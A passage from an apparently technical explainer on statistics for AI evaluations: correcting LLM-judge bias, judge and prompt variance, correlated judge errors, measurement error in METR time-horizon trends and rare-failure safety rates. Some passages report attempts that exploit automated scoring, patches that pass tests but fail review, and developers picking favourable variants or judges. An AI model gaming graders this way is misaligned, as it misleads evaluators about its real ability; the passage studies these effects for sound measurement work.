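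Mathematics was a milder case. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it was about 0.65 for both. The two models were practically tied, but the naive estimate put Gemma 3 significantly behind with either judge, and the shared correction made this false gap larger. PPI++ came within about a point of the true gap.

The naive estimate was sometimes right only because two errors happened to cancel. In law, Mistral Large's scores gave a gain of 2.5 points, close to the true gain of 2.6, even though they were about 39 points too high for both models.

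### Which labels to collect

A credible corrected gain needs human labels on both models' answers. Nab and colleagues reach the same conclusion for clinical trials: when the error may differ between treatments, the calibration sample must include people on each treatment. For the models with true scores of 0.50 and 0.60, 1,000 judged answers and 200 random labels per model would give these intervals for the 10-point gain:

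| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections | −1.5 to 21.5 |
| Human labels alone | 0.3 to 19.7 |
| PPI++ | 2.6 to 17.4 |

The shared correction gave an interval of 3.7 to 16.3 with half as many labels in total. PPI++ is slightly less precise here, but it does not depend on the judge treating both models alike. In practice, the shared correction saves less than half the labels, because an evaluator needs some labels on both models to check whether shared calibration is safe.

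Fiedler recommends making that check before choosing a method, by estimating J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. If the difference is clearly not zero, shared calibration is ruled out. Checking first also makes it harder to choose whichever correction gives the most welcome gain. In biology, the check would have ruled out shared calibration, since J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5 (interval 0.13 to 0.46).

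Passing the check is much less informative than failing it. In engineering, with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9) when the true lead was 1.2. The judge's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma 3 and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma 3, which partly offset the specificity difference in J, even though both differences favoured Gemma 3. In mathematics with the same judge, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but the interval for the difference in sensitivity did not. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

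Small differences are hard to detect even then. Detecting a drop in specificity from 0.8 to 0.7 with 80% power takes about 290 incorrect answers per model, and an undetected drop of that size is enough to create the false 7-point lead in the earlier example. An evaluator who already has labels for both models will usually do better using them in PPI++ than relying on a test that found no difference.

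AICET's results suggest that sharing a correction can work when the human labels cover several models. Its correction was calibrated on human labels for five models' feedback. This reduced the largest error in estimated quality to 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best rule for combining the 14 judges' votes. The labelling took about 200 hours.

Both models should answer the same questions, and people should label both answers to each question in the calibration set. Otherwise one model's labelled questions may be easier by chance, and part of that difference will appear as a gain in the PPI++ estimate. Pairing also narrows the interval, though less than it would with perfect marks. If the models' true results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of a perfectly marked gain. If J is 0.7 and the mistakes on the two answers are unrelated, pairing removes only a quarter of the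 variance that comes from the questions. The interval from the shared correction would then narrow from 3.7–16.3 to 4.5–15.5. Pairing does not correct differential error, so if the judge is more lenient to one model, a paired analysis gives a narrower interval around the same biased estimate.

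## Uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt

Without human labels, an evaluator can't estimate a judge's error rates, but can still measure how much the score depends on the choice of judge and prompt. A stricter judge, or the same judge with a reworded prompt, would have given a different score. The ordinary confidence interval leaves this out because it is calculated from the scatter between questions, and a lenient judge raises the marks on all of them.

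### A floor that more questions cannot lower

Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, treats a score as one of many possible scores that different questions, judges and prompts could have produced. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes its two stages. A G-study estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and a D-study uses these estimates to predict how precise a new design would be. Messing applies the theory to AI evaluations under the name total evaluation error.

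Suppose M judges mark a model's answers to N questions, using V wordings of the judging prompt. In simplified form,

var(score) = σ²(questions)/N + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(prompts)/V + interactions

Here σ²(judges) is the variance between judges' average marks, and σ²(prompts) is the variance between prompts' average marks. An interaction is variation specific to a particular combination, such as one judge with one question. If two judges pass the same number of answers but not the same answers, the question-by-judge interaction is large. Its variance is divided by N × M, so its contribution shrinks as either number grows.

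For example, suppose σ²(questions) is 0.16 and the variance of the question-by-judge interaction is 0.08. Suppose also that the standard deviation of average marks is 3 percentage points across judges (a variance of 0.0009) and 2 points across prompts (a variance of 0.0004). The table shows the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Questions | Naive margin, one judge and prompt | Full margin, one judge and prompt | Coverage of naive interval | Full margin, three judges and prompts |
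|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 89% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 56% | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 21% | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.1 | 0% | 4.1 |

Coverage here means how often the interval contains the average score over all such judges and prompts, across repeated studies that each draw new ones. With one judge and one prompt, the full margin never falls below 7.1 points, however many questions the judge marks. Three judges using three prompts on 1,000 questions need 9,000 calls and give a margin of 4.9 points, while one judge using one prompt on 10,000 questions needs 10,000 calls and gives a margin of 7.1 points.

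The choice of judge and prompt can account for very little of the variation in individual ratings and still cause most of the uncertainty in the average score. In one of Messing's tests, AI judges rated 150 items for political ideology on a five-point scale. Differences between judges' averages made up 1.7% of the variance in a single rating, and differences between prompts made up 0.46%. Averaging the ratings divides most of the other 98% by 150, which leaves about 0.65% of the single-rating variance. With one judge and one prompt, averaging doesn't reduce the 1.7% or the 0.46%, so together they make up roughly three quarters of the variance of the average. Messing found that naive intervals had 49% coverage in this test, compared with 93% for the corrected ones.

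The corrected intervals are also imperfect, because evaluators must estimate the variance between judges or prompts from the few they tried. With three prompts, Messing's standard formula gives 80% to 90% coverage instead of 95%. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, raises coverage to about 95%.

### Safety marks and multiple-choice answers

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Messing took 141 answers that four models gave to test requests in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Each of three judges marked every answer eight times for each combination of five prompts and three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

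The judges marked 94% of answers safe and were unanimous on most of them. They disagreed about a few borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate, and this interaction between answers and judges was the largest component of the variance in a single mark, at 44%. Differences between answers accounted for 18%, and prompt wording for less than 5%. The 44% depends on the statistical model used, since a logistic model of the same data puts it at 87%. Better judges might not reduce the interaction. In a separate check, it was 61% for three frontier judges and 24% for the original set, which included weaker models.

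This disagreement alone does not make an ordinary interval too narrow. If one judge marks every answer, its idiosyncratic decisions add to the scatter between answers, which the naive standard error already includes. The interval omits differences that affect all answers together, such as a prompt that makes the judge stricter. On AILuminate, Messing found that the naive standard error was 43% smaller than the corrected one, and that coverage was 80% instead of 93%.

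The interaction does make extra judges worthwhile, because their disagreements about individual answers partly average out. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 3%. Messing also calculates that doubling the number of answers in the full experiment would lower the variance by 38.7%. Doubling would lower it by 50% if adding answers could remove all the variance. The smaller reduction implies that about 23% of the variance would remain however many answers the evaluator added.

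MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has an answer key and needs no judge. Messing gave 200 of its questions to three models with several wordings of the instructions. Differences between questions made up 43% of the variance, differences in which questions were hard for each model made up 21%, and the wording made up less than 1%. The naive standard error was 57% smaller than the corrected one, but the corrected one also allows for the choice of model being tested, which is irrelevant to a claim about one named model. The 57% therefore doesn't show that the naive standard error is worse here than for AILuminate. For each model's own score, the naive interval had 93% coverage.

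In the MMLU test, which had a fixed number of calls, asking each question three times with the same wording used two thirds of the calls on repeats and barely improved precision. Using every available question first and then adding new wordings worked better, halving the error compared with a single wording. Part of this advantage comes from the small pool of 200 questions, since an evaluator with a larger pool could have kept adding questions.

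### This judge, or judges in general?

The interval needs the judge term when the claim is about the mark a typical judge would give. If a developer instead reports that a named judge with a published prompt marks 94% of answers safe, the choice of judge adds no uncertainty and the ordinary interval is correct. Statisticians call the judge a random effect in the first case and a fixed effect in the second.

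Messing treats prompts as random because an evaluator could have worded the same question in many equivalent ways. He treats judges as fixed because they are specific choices, not draws from a population, and recommends reporting separately how much the result changes with the judge. His 95% interval for AILuminate, 94.2% plus or minus 2.8 points, therefore describes the average of the three judges used, and a different set of judges could give a result outside it.

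Most readers want to know what share of the answers is actually safe, and neither average measures that. PPI++ uses human labels for a random sample of the answers to estimate that share whichever judge the evaluator chooses, so its interval doesn't need a term for the choice of judge.

Questions can also be treated as fixed or random. They are fixed if the claim is about the benchmark itself and random if it is about similar questions in general. For claims about similar questions, the full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses a generalized linear mixed model. This is a regression for right-or-wrong outcomes that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution. When fitted to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but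 required more assumptions about the data.

The statistical model divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the logic problems, while adding new questions would reduce it more for the table problems. The statistical model leaves out variation between judges and between prompts, so if a single judge marks an open-ended benchmark, the interval would still be too narrow for a claim about judges in general.

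### What happens to comparisons

A judge's general leniency mostly cancels in the gain between two models, but differential error does not. In a variance decomposition, differential error appears as a model-by-judge interaction. Suppose the gap that judges wrongly find between two equally good models has a standard deviation of 2 points across judges. The margin of error for a gain between two models then cannot fall below 3.9 points with one judge or 2.3 points with three. Messing's decomposition has no term for this interaction, although it matters most for comparing models.

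A study of AI agents shows how large such an interaction can be. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Some models do better with one scaffold and others with another, just as some do better with one judge. Hardy and colleagues measured reliability as

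reliability = σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + error variance]

where the error variance covers everything else that could change the ranking. On nine of the benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of complete agents was 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models it was only 0.15 to 0.84, because an advantage that depends on the scaffold then counts as error.

Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of any of the model rankings by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. For a ranking meant to cover many kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

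### Picking the best result

The interval also assumes that the evaluator did not choose the judge and prompt after seeing the scores. In the worked example, scores from different judge-and-prompt combinations have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who tried ten combinations and reported the highest score would gain about 5.5 points without improving the model.

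A developer can also select among versions of a model. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score. Chatbot Arena's intervals account for the sampling of users' votes but not for this selection, and more votes would only narrow the interval around the selected score. Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces the noise that a developer can exploit. In Messing's simulation of a developer submitting ten variants, using three judges and five prompts cut the expected score inflation by 46%, while using eight prompts with a single judge cut it by only 12%.

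### Judges that agree can all be wrong

A variance component for judges measures how much judges differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and three judges, marking an unlimited number of answers, give it 55%, 56% and 57%. The average is 56%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Even with the wide multiplier used for three observations, the interval runs from 53.5% to 58.5% and excludes the true score. Adding more judges that make the same mistakes would narrow the interval further.

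Real judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. When M judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

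Newer and more accurate judges are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known preference. On a general benchmark, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On safety data, average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The three judges were worth about 1.4 independent judges on both datasets. On the safety data, their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, no better than the average judge.

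Judges' votes on the same pair are correlated, so an evaluator who counts each vote as a separate observation will get an interval that is too narrow. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs, each marked by ten open-weight judges. For one category of questions, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples. A test that used each pair as one observation found one in 52%. The second test accounts for the correlation, but it still can't detect an error that all the judges share.

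Disagreement between judges is still useful for finding doubtful answers. In another of Messing's tests, nine people judged which country each of 50 AI responses favoured, and AI judges marked the same responses using 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature. The combinations tended to be less accurate on responses where they disagreed more (a correlation of −0.68). Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement with the human majority from 76% for a typical single combination to 80%.

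No amount of unlabelled data can reveal the shared errors that remain. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that, apart from extreme cases, true scores cannot be recovered from judges' marks alone, however many questions and judges there are. Suppose a judge passes 55% of model A's answers and 62% of model B's. These results fit all of the following cases:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True score of A | True score of B | Gain |
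|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |

B is ahead in every row. Vossler and colleagues show that right-or-wrong marks are enough to recover the order of the models if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. If the judge uses three or more grades, even the order can be impossible to recover.

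## Slopes in trends of AI capability

Claims about the pace of AI progress also depend on slopes. Some of these slopes use an explanatory variable that is itself an estimate, which a comparison of two models does not. Error in that variable can attenuate the slope, as it does in dietary studies.

| Question | Outcome | Explanatory variable | Where the main error sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does success fall as tasks get longer? | Pass or fail | Human time for the task | Explanatory variable |
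| How fast are AI capabilities growing? | Time horizon or pass rate | Release date | Outcome |
| How much does extra computation help? | Benchmark score | Estimated training compute | Explanatory variable |
| What does a score imply for real work? | Time saved, or length of task | Benchmark score | Explanatory variable |

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and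 public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

METR gets from test results to a doubling time with two regressions. For each model, it fits a success curve,

log-odds of success = b(h − x)

where x is the logarithm of the human time for a task, h is the logarithm of the model's horizon, and b is the slope. The curve crosses 50% where x equals h. METR then fits a trend line through the values of h for successive models, with release date as the explanatory variable. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

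Unlike release dates, human times are inexact. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most come from paying skilled people to attempt the task and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. The suite that METR used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, only five had been timed with people.

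### What noisy task times do to the trend

The derivation below applies the dietary formulas to METR's method and is not METR's own. Suppose the error in log task times is classical, so that a measured time w equals x plus independent noise, and suppose the true log times follow a normal distribution with mean μ. The expected true value for a task measured at w is then μ + λ(w − μ), where λ is the attenuation factor. Putting this into the success curve flattens its slope from b to about λb. It also moves the point where the curve crosses 50%, which is now at

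apparent h = μ + (h − μ)/λ

The noise pushes every estimated horizon away from the average task length. Models with horizons below the average seem weaker than they are, and models with horizons above it seem stronger. The trend line is therefore too steep by a factor of 1/λ, and the estimated doubling time is too short, at λ times its true value. Release dates have no measurement error, so an analyst who looked only at the trend line would find nothing to correct.

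METR's data give a rough value for λ. METR (2026) estimated the noise using tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both an estimate and a later human time. On the natural log scale, the standard deviation was 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an expert's estimate, so 80% of single human times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true value, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. If every timed task had two successful attempts, the average error variance would be 0.71 × 0.78²/2 + 0.29 × 1.05², or 0.54. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If 95% of them lie in a range that wide, the measured log times have a variance of 5.5, and λ is 1 − 0.54/5.5 = 0.90.

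The next table uses METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and its 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. It also uses a geometric mean task time of 10 minutes, which is an assumption.

| λ | Doubling time after correction | Horizon of Opus 4.6 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 131 days | 12 hours |
| 0.95 | 138 days | 9.7 hours |
| 0.90 | 146 days | 7.8 hours |
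| 0.80 | 164 days | 5.1 hours |

A λ of 0.90 lengthens the doubling time by 11% but cuts the horizon of the strongest model by a third. The doubling time changes little because the tasks range in length from seconds to more than a day. If the noise were the same but task lengths spanned only a factor of 100, λ would be about 0.6 and the true doubling time would be 215 days. A suite that drops its short tasks to focus on hard ones therefore needs more accurate human completion times. The same 11% correction would lengthen the latest doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.0, but the newer tasks need their own estimate of λ.

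Berkson error has a different effect. It arises if the experts' estimates behave like good predictions, with the true times scattered around them. The success rate at each estimated length then averages over tasks that are really shorter and tasks that are really longer. This flattens the curve on both sides of 50% but doesn't move the point where it crosses 50%, so the 50% horizon and its doubling time are unbiased. The flattening shortens the 80% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds four times in five. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a true 80% horizon of 71 minutes, Berkson error with a standard deviation of 1.05 would lower the 80% horizon to about 61 minutes.

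Human times are probably closer to the classical case, since people's times vary around the typical time for the task. Expert estimates could contain both classical and Berkson error, and if much of it is Berkson, a λ of 0.90 overstates the correction.

### METR's own correction

METR tried to remove the noise with SIMEX, which adds noise and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, close to the 7.8 hours in the table. The match is partly coincidence, because the 10-minute average is an assumption. When METR fitted a single slope b for all models instead of one for each, the horizon was about 8 hours 20 minutes before the correction, which lowered it by only another 6%. METR considers the correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In its simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contain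 sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

METR also found that task-time noise made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the formula above predicts a gradual effect. The shape of the task distribution may explain this. If true lengths are spread evenly rather than normally distributed, about as many tasks in the middle of the range are overestimated as underestimated, so recorded times there are right on average. Near the top, there are no tasks of greater length to be underestimated, so the longest recorded times are mostly overestimates. This would inflate the measured horizons only of models near the top, which bends the end of the trend line upward and looks like acceleration.

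The measurements are also worst at the top of the range. No task in that suite takes more than 30 hours, so the tasks of 8 hours or more differ by less than a factor of 4, which is about the size of a typical expert's error. When METR capped all task times at 8 hours as a simple check, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so extreme overestimates of a few task times do not explain the long horizons.

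### What the published intervals include

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The intervals therefore account for the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but the bootstrap treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as exact.

METR's confidence intervals for recent models are wide because these models could complete nearly all the tasks in its suite. METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added a warning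 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an early version of the suite had only six samples between 2 and 4 hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests. In the later suite, leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop comes from a handful of optimisation tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

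The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), a bigger change than a λ of 0.90 would cause. Reasonable alternative shapes for the success curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the resulting estimates stay inside METR's intervals, largely because those intervals are wide.

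### Reanalyses of the horizon data

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through both regressions. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The change in doubling time agrees fairly well with the 11% from a λ of 0.90.

Systematic errors in human times matter more for the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If all human times were off by as much as two people's times usually differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But multiplying every human time by the same number adds a constant to every log horizon, so it doesn't change the doubling time. For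 the same reason, METR's use of the geometric mean rather than the arithmetic mean, which would be about 25% higher, hardly affects the trend.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower, which is the opposite of what noise does. Suppose a task that takes an ordinary expert 10 times as long as another is recorded as taking only 8 times as long. A true doubling time of 131 days would then appear as 145. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the related concern that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

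Nguyen and Fithian questioned the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method, and it moved the horizons of some models in this range outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian treat the human times as accurate, so they cannot say how much of the flat stretch is due to noise. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled trend almost matched METR's original.

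*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Assuming steady exponential growth, it gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Three other growth curves fitted the data about equally well but led to very different forecasts. The time horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 with exponential growth, and between July 2028 and March 2032 with a quadratic curve, in which the growth rate rises. The author warns that these intervals are too narrow because the model treats the times humans take to complete tasks as known.

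The same analysis put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the reanalysis had pooled tasks timed by people with tasks whose times were only estimated. Errors in the estimates then look like real differences in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon, where the two definitions of success agree, is not affected.

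### A grader that becomes more lenient over time

In a trend in pass rates, the explanatory variable is the release date, which is also known exactly, and the error is in the outcome, the pass rate. If the grader's error rates stay constant, the measured rate of progress is J times the true rate, just as a measured gain is J times the true gain, so progress looks slower than it is. If the error rates change from one generation of models to the next, they act like differential error between two models, and progress can look faster than it is.

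METR's study of 296 AI-written code changes contains some evidence of this. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated pass rate and rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). The 95% interval for the difference in slopes runs from about −1 to 20 points a year, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gap in level.

A constant grader error could not produce this pattern if the maintainers' decisions are the standard. The tests seldom reject a patch that maintainers would accept (METR found this on one of the 27 issues it checked), so sensitivity is close to 1 and J is about equal to specificity. If acceptable patches rise from 20% to 30% in a year and specificity stays at 0.75, the pass rate rises from 40% to 47.5%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 10. For the pass rate to rise by more than 10 points, the tests must pass a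 growing share of unacceptable patches. If specificity falls from 0.75 to 0.60 over the year, the pass rate rises from 40% to 58%, a gain of 18 points.

This can happen even if the tests stay the same. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, METR found little improvement in how often maintainers accepted patches. But many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed, and their only fault was poor code quality, which the tests don't detect.

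METR repeated the comparison in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets, and a positive slope difference means the automated pass rate rose faster.

| Analysis | Gap in level, points | Difference in slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without rescaling for maintainers' noise | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
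| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap in level appears in every row, but the difference in slope changes sign between projects. The slope difference is estimated from only five models, and dropping GPT-5 to keep only the leaders cuts it by more than half. METR's intervals for the slopes also don't account for the choice of those five models.

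The main result divides each acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human-written patches. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. Based on METR's figures, the automated pass rate rose by about 28 percentage points a year and the acceptance rate by about 12.5, which the correction raises to 18.4.

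The 68% could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the gap in level varies from 16 to 30 points and the difference in slope from 5 to 13 points a year. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the level gap from 2.7 to about 4.3 points, so its interval becomes 16 to 33. The standard error of the slope difference rises only from 5.5 to about 5.8, because most of its uncertainty comes from the patches.

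METR's time horizons also depend on automatic scoring, so a change in its leniency could affect them. Suppose the share of failed attempts that the scorer passes rises from 10% to 20% over a year. For a success curve about as steep as that of Opus 4.6, the apparent horizon would grow by an extra factor of about 1.6, and a true doubling time of 131 days would look like roughly 105. This distortion is larger than the one from noisy task times and in the same direction. METR limits the problem by searching for attempts that exploit the scoring and having several people review them, but this would not catch faults that the scorer misses in solutions that don't exploit it.

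Claims of acceleration compare two slopes. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports on METR's analysis of AECI, a set of benchmark scores at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate for capabilities more broadly, which is twice the earlier pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Dividing one slope by another cancels any constant multiplier, including J and 1/λ, so a steady grader error would not make progress appear to accelerate, but a grader that became more lenient only to recent models would.

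### Compute and benchmark scores as predictors

AI developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so analysts who relate performance to training compute must estimate it. Suppose that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth, which means the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.24 orders of magnitude. If the models' true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, λ is 0.94 and the estimated slope is nearly right. Among leading models of the same year, true compute might have a standard deviation of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Then λ is 0.60, and extra compute appears to help only 60% as much as it does.

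Error in the compute estimates also biases regressions that include release date to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Compute tends to rise over time, so the date picks up part of the effect of compute. Suppose that growing compute and better algorithms each truly add 5 points a year, and that models' compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude around its trend. With the same error in the compute estimates, the regression would estimate about 4 points a year for compute and 6 for algorithms.

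The bias in the slope also depends on the type of error. Assigning each model the average compute for its class introduces Berkson error, which leaves a straight-line slope unbiased. Inferring missing compute from a model's benchmark results would make the relation between compute and those results look too strong, because the compute estimates would already depend on the results they are meant to explain.

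Benchmark scores used as predictors contain both sampling error and grader error. Suppose an analyst relates the hours a model saves programmers to its score on a 200-question test, and that true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across models. A score near 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so λ is 0.69. If the grader also has a J of 0.7, a 1-point difference in true scores appears as 0.7 points, which raises the hours saved per measured point. The two errors partly offset each other, and the measured slope is about 0.74 times the true one.

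An analyst should correct such a slope when estimating how many hours a real improvement in ability saves, but not when predicting the hours a new model will save from its measured score. The uncorrected line already gives the best straight-line prediction from a noisy score, but only if the new model comes from a similar population, with the same errors in its score and the same kind of work to do.

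*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes a case where the work being predicted differed from the benchmark tasks. Some forecasters extend METR's trend by predicting time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam compared these predictions with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Noise in the index cannot explain this gap, because it would flatten the fitted line and make predictions for the strongest models too short. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than tasks that a program can score. In nutritional epidemiology, this would be called a failure of transportability. Correcting the slope for noise would make the predictions for strong models even longer.

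## Safety estimates when failures are rare

When almost every answer in a safety evaluation is safe, a judge's mistakes on safe answers can outnumber the real failures. The correction formulas are the same as for a capability score, but sensitivity is now the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) is the share of safe answers that it flags.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

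Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and a judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 2% of safe ones. With 10,000 prompts, a typical result is:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The observed rate is 2.8%, with a naive 95% interval of 2.5% to 3.1%. The observed rate is nearly three times the true rate because 71% of the flagged answers are safe. If the judge caught every harmful answer, the observed rate would rise to 3.0%, further from the true rate.

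With a J of 0.78, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives (2.78 − 2)/0.78 = 1.0%. But the evaluator has to estimate the false-alarm rate. Among 500 labelled safe answers, the judge would flag about 10, but it could easily flag 5 or 15 by chance, which would change the corrected rate to 2.3% or −0.3%. With 500 safe and 100 harmful labelled answers, the variance formula for a single score gives an interval of −0.6% to 2.6%, or 0 to 2.6% after removing the impossible negative values.

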